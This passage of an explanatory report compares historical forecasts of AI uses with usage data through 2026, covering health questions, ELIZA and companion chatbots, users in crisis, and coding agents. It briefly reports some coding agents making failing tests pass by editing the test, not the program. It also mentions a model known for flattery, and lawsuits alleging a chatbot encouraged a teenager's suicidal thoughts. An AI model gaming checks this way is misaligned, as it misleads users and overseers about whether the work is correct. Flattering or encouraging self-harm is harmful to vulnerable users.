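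Claude's use, like ChatGPT's, is becoming more personal. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% in three months, partly because students were on holiday and partly because more casual users had signed up. The newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for those who had joined a year earlier. The earliest users were more likely to use Claude for AI research or start-up fundraising, and the newest for haikus, sports scores and party food. Early adopters were evidently unrepresentative of later users, so a forecast based on them would have predicted too much technical work.

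In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They sorted these with a scheme that labour economists use to classify how people spend their time. Schooling was the most common use in two thirds of the 227 countries and territories. People in poorer countries tended to use Copilot more for schooling (a correlation of −0.64 with income) and less for leisure (0.69).

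Daepp and Slaughter took at most 250 users from each country, so a small island counts as much as India. Their sample suits comparisons between countries but cannot give a worldwide usage share. Because it counts people, it also helps test Kokotajlo's claim that most people would sometimes chat for fun. About 68% of users had at least one leisure conversation, but leisure includes hobbies and idle curiosity as well as play, so the claim is plausible but not proved.

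The main use of a single assistant can differ by device. In its *Copilot Usage Report 2025*, Microsoft analysed 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025. Health was the leading topic on phones at every hour of the day, while work and technology led on computers during office hours. People have their phones with them in bed and in doctors' waiting rooms, so the device may influence what they ask as much as the assistant does.

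compar:IA, a French government website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, is an extreme case of a service with a special audience. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that science, technology and education made up 32% of its prompts, and health 3.2%. They suspect that heavy use in schools explains the mix. Someone who predicted that AI would mainly be a teaching aid could cite this service or Bing Copilot as evidence, but ChatGPT's logs offer much less support.

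### Health questions

Estimates of how much people use AI for health differ by a factor of eight, mostly because they count different things.

| Data | What is counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| compar:IA, to February 2026 | Prompts about health, wellness and medicine | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT worldwide, January 2026 | Messages about healthcare | Over 5% |
| ChatGPT in the United States, July 2025 to June 2026 | Conversations mainly about health and medicine | 10% |
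| ChatGPT worldwide, January 2026 | Weekly users who ask about healthcare at least once a week | 25% |

The worldwide figures come from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). The American figure comes from Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which about 74,000 volunteers shared their conversations. Health was the largest of its 28 subjects, ahead of work and making images. But health is a minor use of ChatGPT on OpenAI's list, which groups it with fitness and beauty under practical guidance.

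OpenAI did not plan for people to use ChatGPT for healthcare. In March 2023, it warned in its usage policies against using its models to diagnose or treat serious medical conditions. Less than three years later, it called ChatGPT an important ally for patients and reported that over 40 million people a day asked it about healthcare. In the United States, many of these messages are about the health system rather than illness, including 1.6 to 1.9 million a week about health insurance.

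OpenAI also reports that seven in ten American health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT helps when doctors are unavailable. But a clinic open from 8 to 5 on weekdays is closed for 73% of the week, so people asking at a constant rate would produce about the same figure. Because people sleep for part of that time, they probably do ask somewhat more often when they are awake and clinics are closed. The Rutgers data are more informative, showing that health rises to about one in eight conversations at five or six in the morning, when worried people are awake and have few others to ask.

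Some of these everyday questions have high stakes. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rate the stakes in about 250,000 Claude conversations. About a third involved no task to rate. Of the rest, 56% were rated consequential or high-stakes, meaning that a mistake would be hard to undo, affect other people or cost a lot. Legal and financial guidance ranked highest. Personal health and lifestyle ranked near the bottom, but the scale gives more weight to tasks that outsiders will see, so a private decision to ignore chest pain could score lower than a press release. The stakes of health questions are therefore likely to be higher than this ranking implies.

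### Which uses forecasters saw coming

Forecasters had named several of the largest uses long before chat assistants existed. In 1964, RAND's panels predicted automated libraries. People now use ChatGPT to look up information, which Deming describes as basically the same as a Google search. Firschein and colleagues included a robot tutor in their 1973 list, and tutoring now makes up about a tenth of ChatGPT messages. These forecasts were decades early, but someone who had collected the most common items from the old lists would have had a fair idea of what people would want.

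In the 2025 study, about two thirds of writing requests were to change text the user had supplied, by editing, shortening or translating it. In 2020 OpenAI had instead expected GPT-3 to generate text, and after ChatGPT's release in 2022 many teachers feared that students would stop writing their own essays. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT within weeks. IBM's 1971 panel, which expected computers to proofread letters people had written, came closer to predicting how people would mostly use AI for writing than most people did in 2022.

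The logs don't settle the argument about cheating, however. Chatterji said in the recorded discussion that users had "presumably" written the text they supplied, but nobody can tell from a message whether an essay came from the student, a friend or another chatbot. Shao and colleagues found that people who ask Claude to produce something usually rework it, and that only 13 to 21% take the output unchanged, depending on the stakes, but their data don't cover what people do after they leave the chat.

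Forecasters underestimated everyday personal advice more than any other use. Nearly every old list included medical diagnosis, but as a service for doctors or for patients with a definite complaint. Deming's example of practical guidance is a 65-year-old with a sore hamstring who wants stretches. Apart from Kokotajlo, almost nobody predicted that requests like this would add up to one of the largest uses of AI.

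Small everyday uses were easy to miss because forecasters usually thought in terms of products. A company can sell a translation or tutoring program, but few people would buy a separate product to suggest stretches or decide what to cook. Asking a general assistant one more question takes almost no extra money or effort, so thousands of needs too small to support their own products could add up to more use than the applications forecasters had listed.

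## 1966–2026: Companionship and emotional support

People began confiding in computers in the 1960s, almost as soon as a program could answer them in sentences. Two men who had written such programs made opposite forecasts about where this would lead.

### ELIZA and its users

ELIZA, a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, ran on a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and typed its replies on the user's typewriter. *ELIZA* (1966) explains how it produced them. The program scanned the user's sentence for keywords and kept the one with the highest rank. It tried the patterns attached to that keyword until one matched the sentence, then rearranged the pieces of the sentence into a reply.

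Weizenbaum illustrates ELIZA's method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". One pattern for the keyword "you" matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". This splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reply rule puts only the third piece into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". ELIZA had no information about what "hate" means and would have handled "tickle" the same way.

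In the sample conversation, a young woman types "my boyfriend made me come here", and ELIZA repeats the remark with the pronouns changed. Later it asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father, and she answers "Bullies". That word matches none of ELIZA's keywords, so the program retrieves her earlier remark and asks whether her answer has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come, which makes it look as if it has noticed a shrewd connection.

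Weizenbaum chose to imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant about them. The patient assumes the request has a purpose, and so supplies the understanding that the program lacks.

Joseph Weizenbaum hoped that explaining how ELIZA worked would make it seem less magical. But in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalls that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he never meant it as a chatbot. The forecasts of AI companionship therefore came from people's reactions to ELIZA, not from the program itself.

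### Colby's clinic and Weizenbaum's warning

A month after Weizenbaum's paper, *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) described a similar program as a possible treatment. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, and his colleagues expected that, if the method worked, one computer could treat "several hundred patients an hour" in hospitals that were short of therapists. Human therapists would help design and run the system. Colby also thought large mental hospitals already dehumanised their patients, so a computer that answered each of them might be an improvement.

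In 1976, Weizenbaum warned that even brief contact with a simple program could lead ordinary people into delusions about it. This was a forecast of how people would behave, though he gave no dates or numbers. He also argued that computers should not replace people in work that requires respect, understanding and love, which is a moral claim that usage data can't test.

Colby's forecast is easier to check because it specifies a use, a place and a rate. Decades later, he still introduced himself in *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program* as a psychiatrist who wanted computers to conduct talk therapy, and he sold a program for people with depression. Hospitals never adopted such programs on the scale he had imagined. From 2017, Woebot, a therapy app with mostly scripted replies, came closer, but its maker shut it down in 2025, partly because of the cost of getting regulators'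 approval.

### Companions as products

Companies found a much larger market for programs that offered companionship without claiming to treat anyone. Microsoft launched the companion chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014, and its researchers reported in 2018 that it had reached 660 million users. Replika followed in 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died, and noticed that people used it to talk about themselves. Replika stores details about its user and plays a friend or romantic partner.

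Two former Google engineers opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. It offers user-created characters, from film heroes to therapists. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. This comparison overstates Character.AI's relative use, because one conversation can contain dozens of queries, while a search often takes only one.

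Few AI researchers predicted mass use of this kind. Firschein and colleagues mentioned companionship in 1974, but only as a side effect of other machines. David Levy, who had worked on computer chess, predicted in *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007) that people would commonly fall in love with robots by about 2050. He was right that people would become attached to AI, but he expected that the AI would need a body. Around the same time, the British AI researcher Yorick Wilks led a European project on software companions that would stay with their owners for years. The closest forecast was Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, in which hundreds of millions of people chatted with AI partly for fun.

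The systematic forecasts left companionship out. Grace's 2016 survey of experts covered telephone banking and pop songs, but not companionship. The Stanford panel of the same year didn't give it a separate domain, although XiaoIce already had millions of users. Exposure scores can't measure it either, because they rely on O\*NET, which describes paid work rather than friendship.

Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, explained in 2023 why companionship could come early. He said a company that launches an AI doctor has to be very careful about false information, whereas a friend is entertainment and may make things up. Weizenbaum had chosen a therapist for much the same reason: the program's lack of knowledge would not show in that role. Forecasters who ranked uses by value would easily have missed companionship, which became practical because mistakes seemed to matter so little.

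### A third of people and a fiftieth of messages

Estimates of how common this use is seem to conflict badly. Two come from company logs, one in the 2025 study of ChatGPT messages and the other in Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). Marc Zao-Sanders ranked uses for *Harvard Business Review* in 2025 from what people had written about them, largely on forums such as Reddit. Aubakirova and colleagues counted tokens on OpenRouter. Others asked people directly. They include the polling company Gallup, whose survey Gault (2026) describes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, and Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

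| Data | What is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Adults' messages | Relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, games and role-play 0.4% |
| Claude, 2025 | Conversations | Emotional conversations 2.9%, of which companionship and role-play make up less than 0.5 points |
| *Harvard Business Review*, 2025 | Uses that people wrote about | Therapy and companionship ranked first |
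| OpenRouter, 2025 | Tokens through open-weight models, which anyone can download | Role-play about half |
| Gallup, 2026 | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | 33% had used AI as a companion |
| Kirk and colleagues, 2025 | British adults, over the past year | 33% for company or emotional support, 8% weekly, 4% daily |

An invented example shows how most of these can be true together. Suppose 100 people each send an assistant 250 messages a month. Four of them turn to it for company every day, eight once a week and 21 once a month, sending three messages each time.

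| | People | Messages for company in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4 | 4 × 30 × 3 = 360 |
| Weekly | 8 | 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 |
| Monthly | 21 | 21 × 1 × 3 = 63 |
| Total | 33 | 519 |

In a survey, 33% of these people would report using AI for companionship. In the company's logs, the same use would account for 519 of 25,000 messages, or 2.1%. The four daily users send 69% of those 519 messages. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations and found a similar concentration, with a small number of users accounting for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

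ChatGPT users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so even a 1.9% share was nearly 50 million a day.

The definitions differ as well. Most of Anthropic's 2.9% is coaching and advice about other people. Anthropic first removed requests for stories and fictional dialogue, and counted role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. It also trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, which is partly why such role-play made up less than 0.1% of conversations.

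Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026 sought guidance on what to do in one's own life. Most of these concerned health, careers or money, so the 6% does not show that use for emotional support has doubled since the earlier figure. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, or 0.7% of the whole sample.

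The *Harvard Business Review* ranking is based on forum posts rather than overall usage. People post about uses that surprised or moved them, and rarely about routine ones such as correcting punctuation. The ranking is reasonable evidence that therapy and companionship matter a great deal to some people, but it doesn't measure their share of usage. It also combines the two, which many people would consider separate uses.

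On OpenRouter, the unit favours long conversations. Chat software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. If every round adds 300 tokens, the model processes 300 tokens in the first round, 600 in the second and 12,000 in the fortieth. A role-play of 40 rounds therefore uses:

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 246,000 tokens

Forty separate questions of the same length would use 12,000 tokens. Role-players also have good reason to choose open-weight models, because the large companies' assistants refuse many sexual or violent scenes. A small fraction of the world's AI users could therefore account for half of the tokens in this group.

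Surveys have the opposite problem, because they can count someone who used a chatbot this way only once, and their wording can be broad. In a survey of 5,500 American schoolchildren by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, nearly two thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old who, before a chemistry test, kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He would count, though few people would call ChatGPT his companion. A question about "significant emotional or social" use sounds narrower, but 27% of American adults who use the internet still reported such use, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

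Under-18s are missing from both companies' logs, but even among Gallup's respondents, companionship came well behind looking things up (82%) and asking for advice (68%). A forecast that very many people would use AI for company would have been right. Companionship was not the dominant use of the general assistants, however, and a forecast that it would be the dominant use of AI would be correct only if measured by tokens on a service such as OpenRouter.

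### Loneliness and its causes

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. In the JED survey, children who turned to AI in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts. Loneliness may lead people to AI, AI may make them lonelier, or something else, such as a move to a new town, may cause both. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations, and both reports warn against assuming that AI is the cause.

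The best known attempt to do better is a trial that Fang and colleagues at MIT ran with OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 adults to nine conditions, each pairing a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a kind of topic (free, personal or impersonal). Participants were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable.

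This is still a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers assigned the voice and topic but let people decide how long to talk. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, but a bad second week could have made someone lonelier and led them to talk more. The assigned conditions had small, mixed effects. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned free conversation. Average loneliness fell a little over the month, but this may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

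In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or, as a control, playing word games. They found no significant overall difference in loneliness or social health, though a study of that size could easily miss a small effect. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their relationships.

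Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial to test whether an AI's warmth makes a difference. They found a direction in a language model's internal calculations that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and made warmer and colder versions of the model by shifting those calculations along it by different amounts. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

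Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Their sadness at parting from the AI grew over the month, and grew faster with the warmer versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This was more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, with roughly one extra case for every 11 people.

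Four weeks of talking to a warm AI did not measurably improve or harm people's emotional or social health. Those who discussed emotional matters ended slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Weizenbaum was right that ordinary people quickly become attached to such programs, but a month of use seems to do most of them little harm.

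The longest study followed people who had chosen a companion for themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavier use spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives the size of this indirect path, in standard deviations:

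−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

That is a very small effect, if it is one at all. The follow-up survey measured heavy use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so an unhappy person might have withdrawn from friends and then turned to Character.AI. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not answer the follow-up, and they may have fared differently.

In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had trained to provide therapy rather than company. The 210 participants were adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Symptoms improved considerably more among those who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list. Staff watched the conversations and could step in, much as Colby had proposed. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, so the trial does not establish that Therabot works as well as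 a therapist.

### Users in crisis

Trials of this size cannot measure rare, severe harm. If one user in a thousand came to serious harm, a trial with 981 participants would contain about one case.

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 are the main evidence on how many people in crisis use a chatbot. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT in a given week, or about 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% (about 1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

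The first group alone averages about 7,000 people an hour over the week, far more than Colby's several hundred. But these people were using a general assistant, while Colby had imagined hospital patients using a system that therapists had designed for them.

Because the events are so rare, small errors in detection can greatly distort the percentages. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged just one user in a thousand, two thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The software could also miss people who hint at their plans instead of stating them. The estimates also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed or helped. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in danger for other reasons.

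Claims that chatbots caused suicides have gone to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI character, died by suicide. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths in those cases. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

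The Raines said their son had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Anthropic found a milder version of this drift in Claude's logs, where long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship. A forecast that sorts products into tutors and companions would miss such cases, and so would safety measures that apply only to companion apps.

Companies changed their products under this pressure. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. The next month it said it had retrained ChatGPT with advice from more than 170 clinicians, and that unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65 to 80% in its own tests. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Anthropic began working with ThroughLine, a specialist in online crisis support.

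Changes to AI products also revealed how attached people had become. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after Italy's data-protection authority acted against it, many users described grief at losing a partner, and the company soon restored the feature for existing customers. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattery, but users protested and within days it restored the model for those who paid. It finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

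California passed the first American state law with detailed safety rules for companion chatbots in October 2025. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine. The law defines a companion chatbot by whether it can meet a person's social needs, whatever its maker sells it for. That definition is sensible because Kirk and colleagues found that most people in Britain who had turned to AI for company or support had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

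## Programming and software agents, up to 2026

Like companionship, programming was missing from most lists of future uses, although people who built computers had been predicting since the 1950s that computers would soon program themselves.

### Automatic programming

In the 1950s, "automatic programming" meant software that translates formulas into machine instructions. To work out a × b + c, a programmer had to write separate instructions to fetch a, multiply it by b, add c and store the result. In FORTRAN, which IBM was developing, one line was enough. IBM's team wrote in 1954 that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". In a sense it did, because hardly anyone now writes machine instructions by hand. But people began to call writing FORTRAN "coding", and FORTRAN programs had bugs too.

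The forecast that programmers would no longer be needed recurred as new tools appeared. Herbert Simon thought in 1960 that programmers were more likely to become extinct than all-powerful. In 1981 a British company sold a program generator called The Last One, a name supposedly chosen because nobody would need to write another program after it. The computer scientist David Parnas observed in 1985 that "automatic programming" had always meant programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time.

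In the 1970s some researchers tried to derive programs from exact logical descriptions of what the programs should do, but one obstacle was writing those descriptions. If the description of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The description must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For a payroll system, a description without such gaps can be about as hard to write as the program itself.

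The forecasters also wrongly expected that people would stop needing programmers. Tools did take over much of programmers' work, as predicted, but cheaper programming increased demand for programs, and by 2023 the United States had more than 1.5 million software developers.

### The Codex model and the experts' dates

In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 on public code and called it Codex. OpenAI's Mark Chen and colleagues tested it on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2% at least once. The first widely used product built on Codex was GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed.

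When OpenAI announced Codex, it divided programming into breaking a problem into simpler ones and matching those to existing code, and expected Codex to help mostly with the second. Chen and colleagues thought the effect on the cost of software might be limited, because engineers do not spend their whole day writing code. This was a sensible forecast for Copilot, but it missed that AI would soon do much of the work of breaking problems down as well.

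Codex could already write the simple sorting programs that experts surveyed in 2016 had expected in 2026. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. AI has probably reached that milestone early too, since public models can now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Neither survey covered how many people would use AI to program.

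### What a coding agent does

A chat assistant can write code for a person to copy and test, while a coding agent tests the code itself and keeps working if something fails. Suppose an online shop offers a discount on orders of ten or more items, but the discount wasn't applied to an order of exactly ten. The owner asks an agent to fix this.

1. The agent searches the shop's files for "discount" and reads the file that calculates prices.
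2. It plans to correct the rule and add a test for an order of ten.
3. It changes "more than 10" to "10 or more".
4. It runs all the tests. The new one passes but an older one fails, because the shopping-basket page has its own copy of the rule and now displays a different total.
5. It reads the error message, corrects the second copy and runs the tests again. They all pass, so it stops and summarises the changes.

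The language model only produces text, so a separate program carries out the actions. When the model writes a command to read a file, the program reads the file and adds its contents to the text the model receives next. The model then writes another command, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer.

Programming suits this method partly because code is text, which language models already produce, and public websites hold enormous amounts of it to learn from. The tests matter even more, because they let the agent find its own mistakes, as it did in step 4 within seconds and without the owner's help. A test helps only if it checks the right thing, and some agents get a failing test to pass by changing the test instead of the program.

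Automatic tests also make training easier. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. Tests let a computer judge millions of attempts at writing code at little expense. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

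Programmers could also build the tools they wanted themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began as one engineer's internal experiment. A travel agent who wanted an AI agent for bookings would have had to wait for someone else to build it.

### The "year of agents" and AI 2027

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Many technology executives and journalists called 2025 the year of agents. Altman's "might" makes his forecast hard to prove wrong, but OpenAI's own use of agents offers a check. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's average worker spent less than 10% of their tokens through August 2025 on Codex, a name OpenAI had reused for a coding agent that April. The average engineer moved most of their use to the agent by December, but the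 legal, finance and recruiting departments did not follow until around April 2026.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He did not specify whose code. That October he said the 90% figure was true of most teams at Anthropic, but it was not true of programmers in general. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much of programmers' work it has replaced. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the programmer's work.

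*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) made more detailed forecasts of how AI would be used. The scenario is best known for its account of AI becoming superhuman in 2027, but its first chapters describe what people would do with agents.

| Forecast in *AI 2027* | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025: companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and it did not catch on widely | Right |
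| Mid-2025: coding agents begin to transform programming | Claude Code was earning at a rate of $500 million a year by September 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026 | Right |
| Mid-2025: people give coding agents instructions through Slack or Teams | Agents worked more independently, but most instructions did not come through these office chat programs | Half right |
| Early 2026: the leading AI company makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with AI's help | Estimates for Anthropic in late 2026 are higher, but very uncertain | Probably right by late 2026 |
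| Late 2026: the job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil" | Tentative signs of less hiring of young people in the jobs that use AI most | Too vague to score |

The first two forecasts deserve the most credit when considered together. Coding agents already existed in April 2025, so their growth was fairly easy to predict, but companies were promoting personal assistants just as eagerly. Kokotajlo and colleagues correctly predicted which of these tools people would use.

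The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace and finds most of the other predictions on schedule. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90%. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions in the first grading concerned computing power, so these percentages don't measure how well the scenario forecast AI's uses.

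The same grading shows that AI's capability and its use can advance at different rates. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, and the AI Futures Project found progress on it surprisingly slow. Yet by April 2026, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the group wrote that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Programmers were evidently willing to pay for agents before they reached 85% on the test.

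The fourth forecast in the table concerns AI's use in AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this is a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the forecasters behind the scenario had considered this kind of speed-up to be behind schedule. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's estimate.

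### Who uses Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI and university researchers, contains the largest published record of agent use. It compares three groups over the 28 days to 11 June 2026: individuals with personal accounts, people whose organisations pay for an account, and OpenAI's own staff. The last column gives Codex's share of all the text each group generated with Codex and ChatGPT together.

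| Group | People who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Fewer than 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The first row implies large differences between individuals. If 100 of them generate 100 units of text, at most one uses Codex, and 16.5 of the units come from it. The other 83.5 come from ChatGPT, or about 0.8 per person. The Codex user therefore generates at least about 20 times as much text with Codex as the average person does with ChatGPT.

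The same concentration appears within professions. Codex produced 88.3% of the tokens generated by engineers in outside organisations, but the average engineer got 26.8% of their tokens from it. Among legal staff, the two figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. If one engineer in four runs agents all day and the other three only chat, the average share is 25%, while agents produce nearly all the tokens. A forecast that agents would do most of the AI work in engineering by mid-2026 would have been right, even though most engineers were not yet working mainly through agents.

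Non-developers are the fastest-growing group of Codex users. Between August 2025 and June 2026 their number grew 137-fold among individuals, 189-fold in organisations and 12-fold at OpenAI. These multiples are large mainly because the starting numbers were tiny. During the same period OpenAI released desktop apps and opened Codex to people on its free plan. Software work is still the most common use in all three settings.

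People also ask for bigger jobs than before. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that a language model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Johnston and colleagues measured what people asked for, and people may have received less. Part of the increase may also come from people sending more requests, which makes them more likely to send at least one large one.

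OpenAI presents its own staff as a preview of how other organisations will work. Those staff have no usage limits, receive training, and know the models unusually well. In functions such as legal and recruiting, agents' share of tokens rose from about 20% to 75% within roughly a month, during a company-wide effort to adopt Codex. Legal departments elsewhere could buy the same product but saw no such shift. As Johnston and colleagues argue, differences this large suggest that adoption depends on the workplace as well as the model. OpenAI's own use is weak evidence that other companies will reach 99.8%.

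### What people do with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. About 56% of the sessions were mainly for writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents, 17% for operating software, 14% for planning or understanding a system, and 13% for analysing data or writing documents.

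Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions in seven months, while data analysis and writing together doubled from about 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expected people to use a coding agent only for code would have missed a fifth of its use by April.

In a typical session, the user writes about four prompts, and each sets off around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This is close to what the advocates of automatic programming wanted, except that users do not have to describe the whole program exactly in advance, because they can look at a first version and ask for changes.

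The old hope that people without programming skills could make their own software has also partly come true. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success, such as passing tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Knowledge of the task mattered more, with apparent novices reaching verified success in 15% of sessions and people with at least intermediate knowledge in 28 to 33%. But a model judged both the person's expertise and the result from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

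Anthropic and OpenAI count non-programmers differently. If a lawyer uses an agent mostly to write scripts that check contracts, Anthropic counts those sessions as legal work, whereas OpenAI's classifier would probably label the lawyer a developer. Anthropic's data will therefore tend to show more use outside the software professions.

OpenAI suspected that coding agents were drawing technical work away from ChatGPT, and Claude's logs show the same shift. Computing and mathematical tasks still made up 35% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026. But Anthropic reports that their share there had fallen by 18% since August 2025, while their share had risen by 14% in the API, which software uses to send requests to Claude. Claude Code accounts for much of the API's traffic.

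### Task lengths and use

The best-known capability forecasts for agents use METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has an agent attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A simple curve of this kind is:

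chance of success = 1 / (1 + t / h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the horizon. An agent with an 8-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour task, an 80% chance on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. A company that needs its agent to succeed 80% of the time would therefore think of it as a 2-hour agent.

In METR's original paper of March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Continuing that trend for the 20 months to November 2026 gives:

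50 × 2^(20/7) ≈ 360 minutes, or 6 hours

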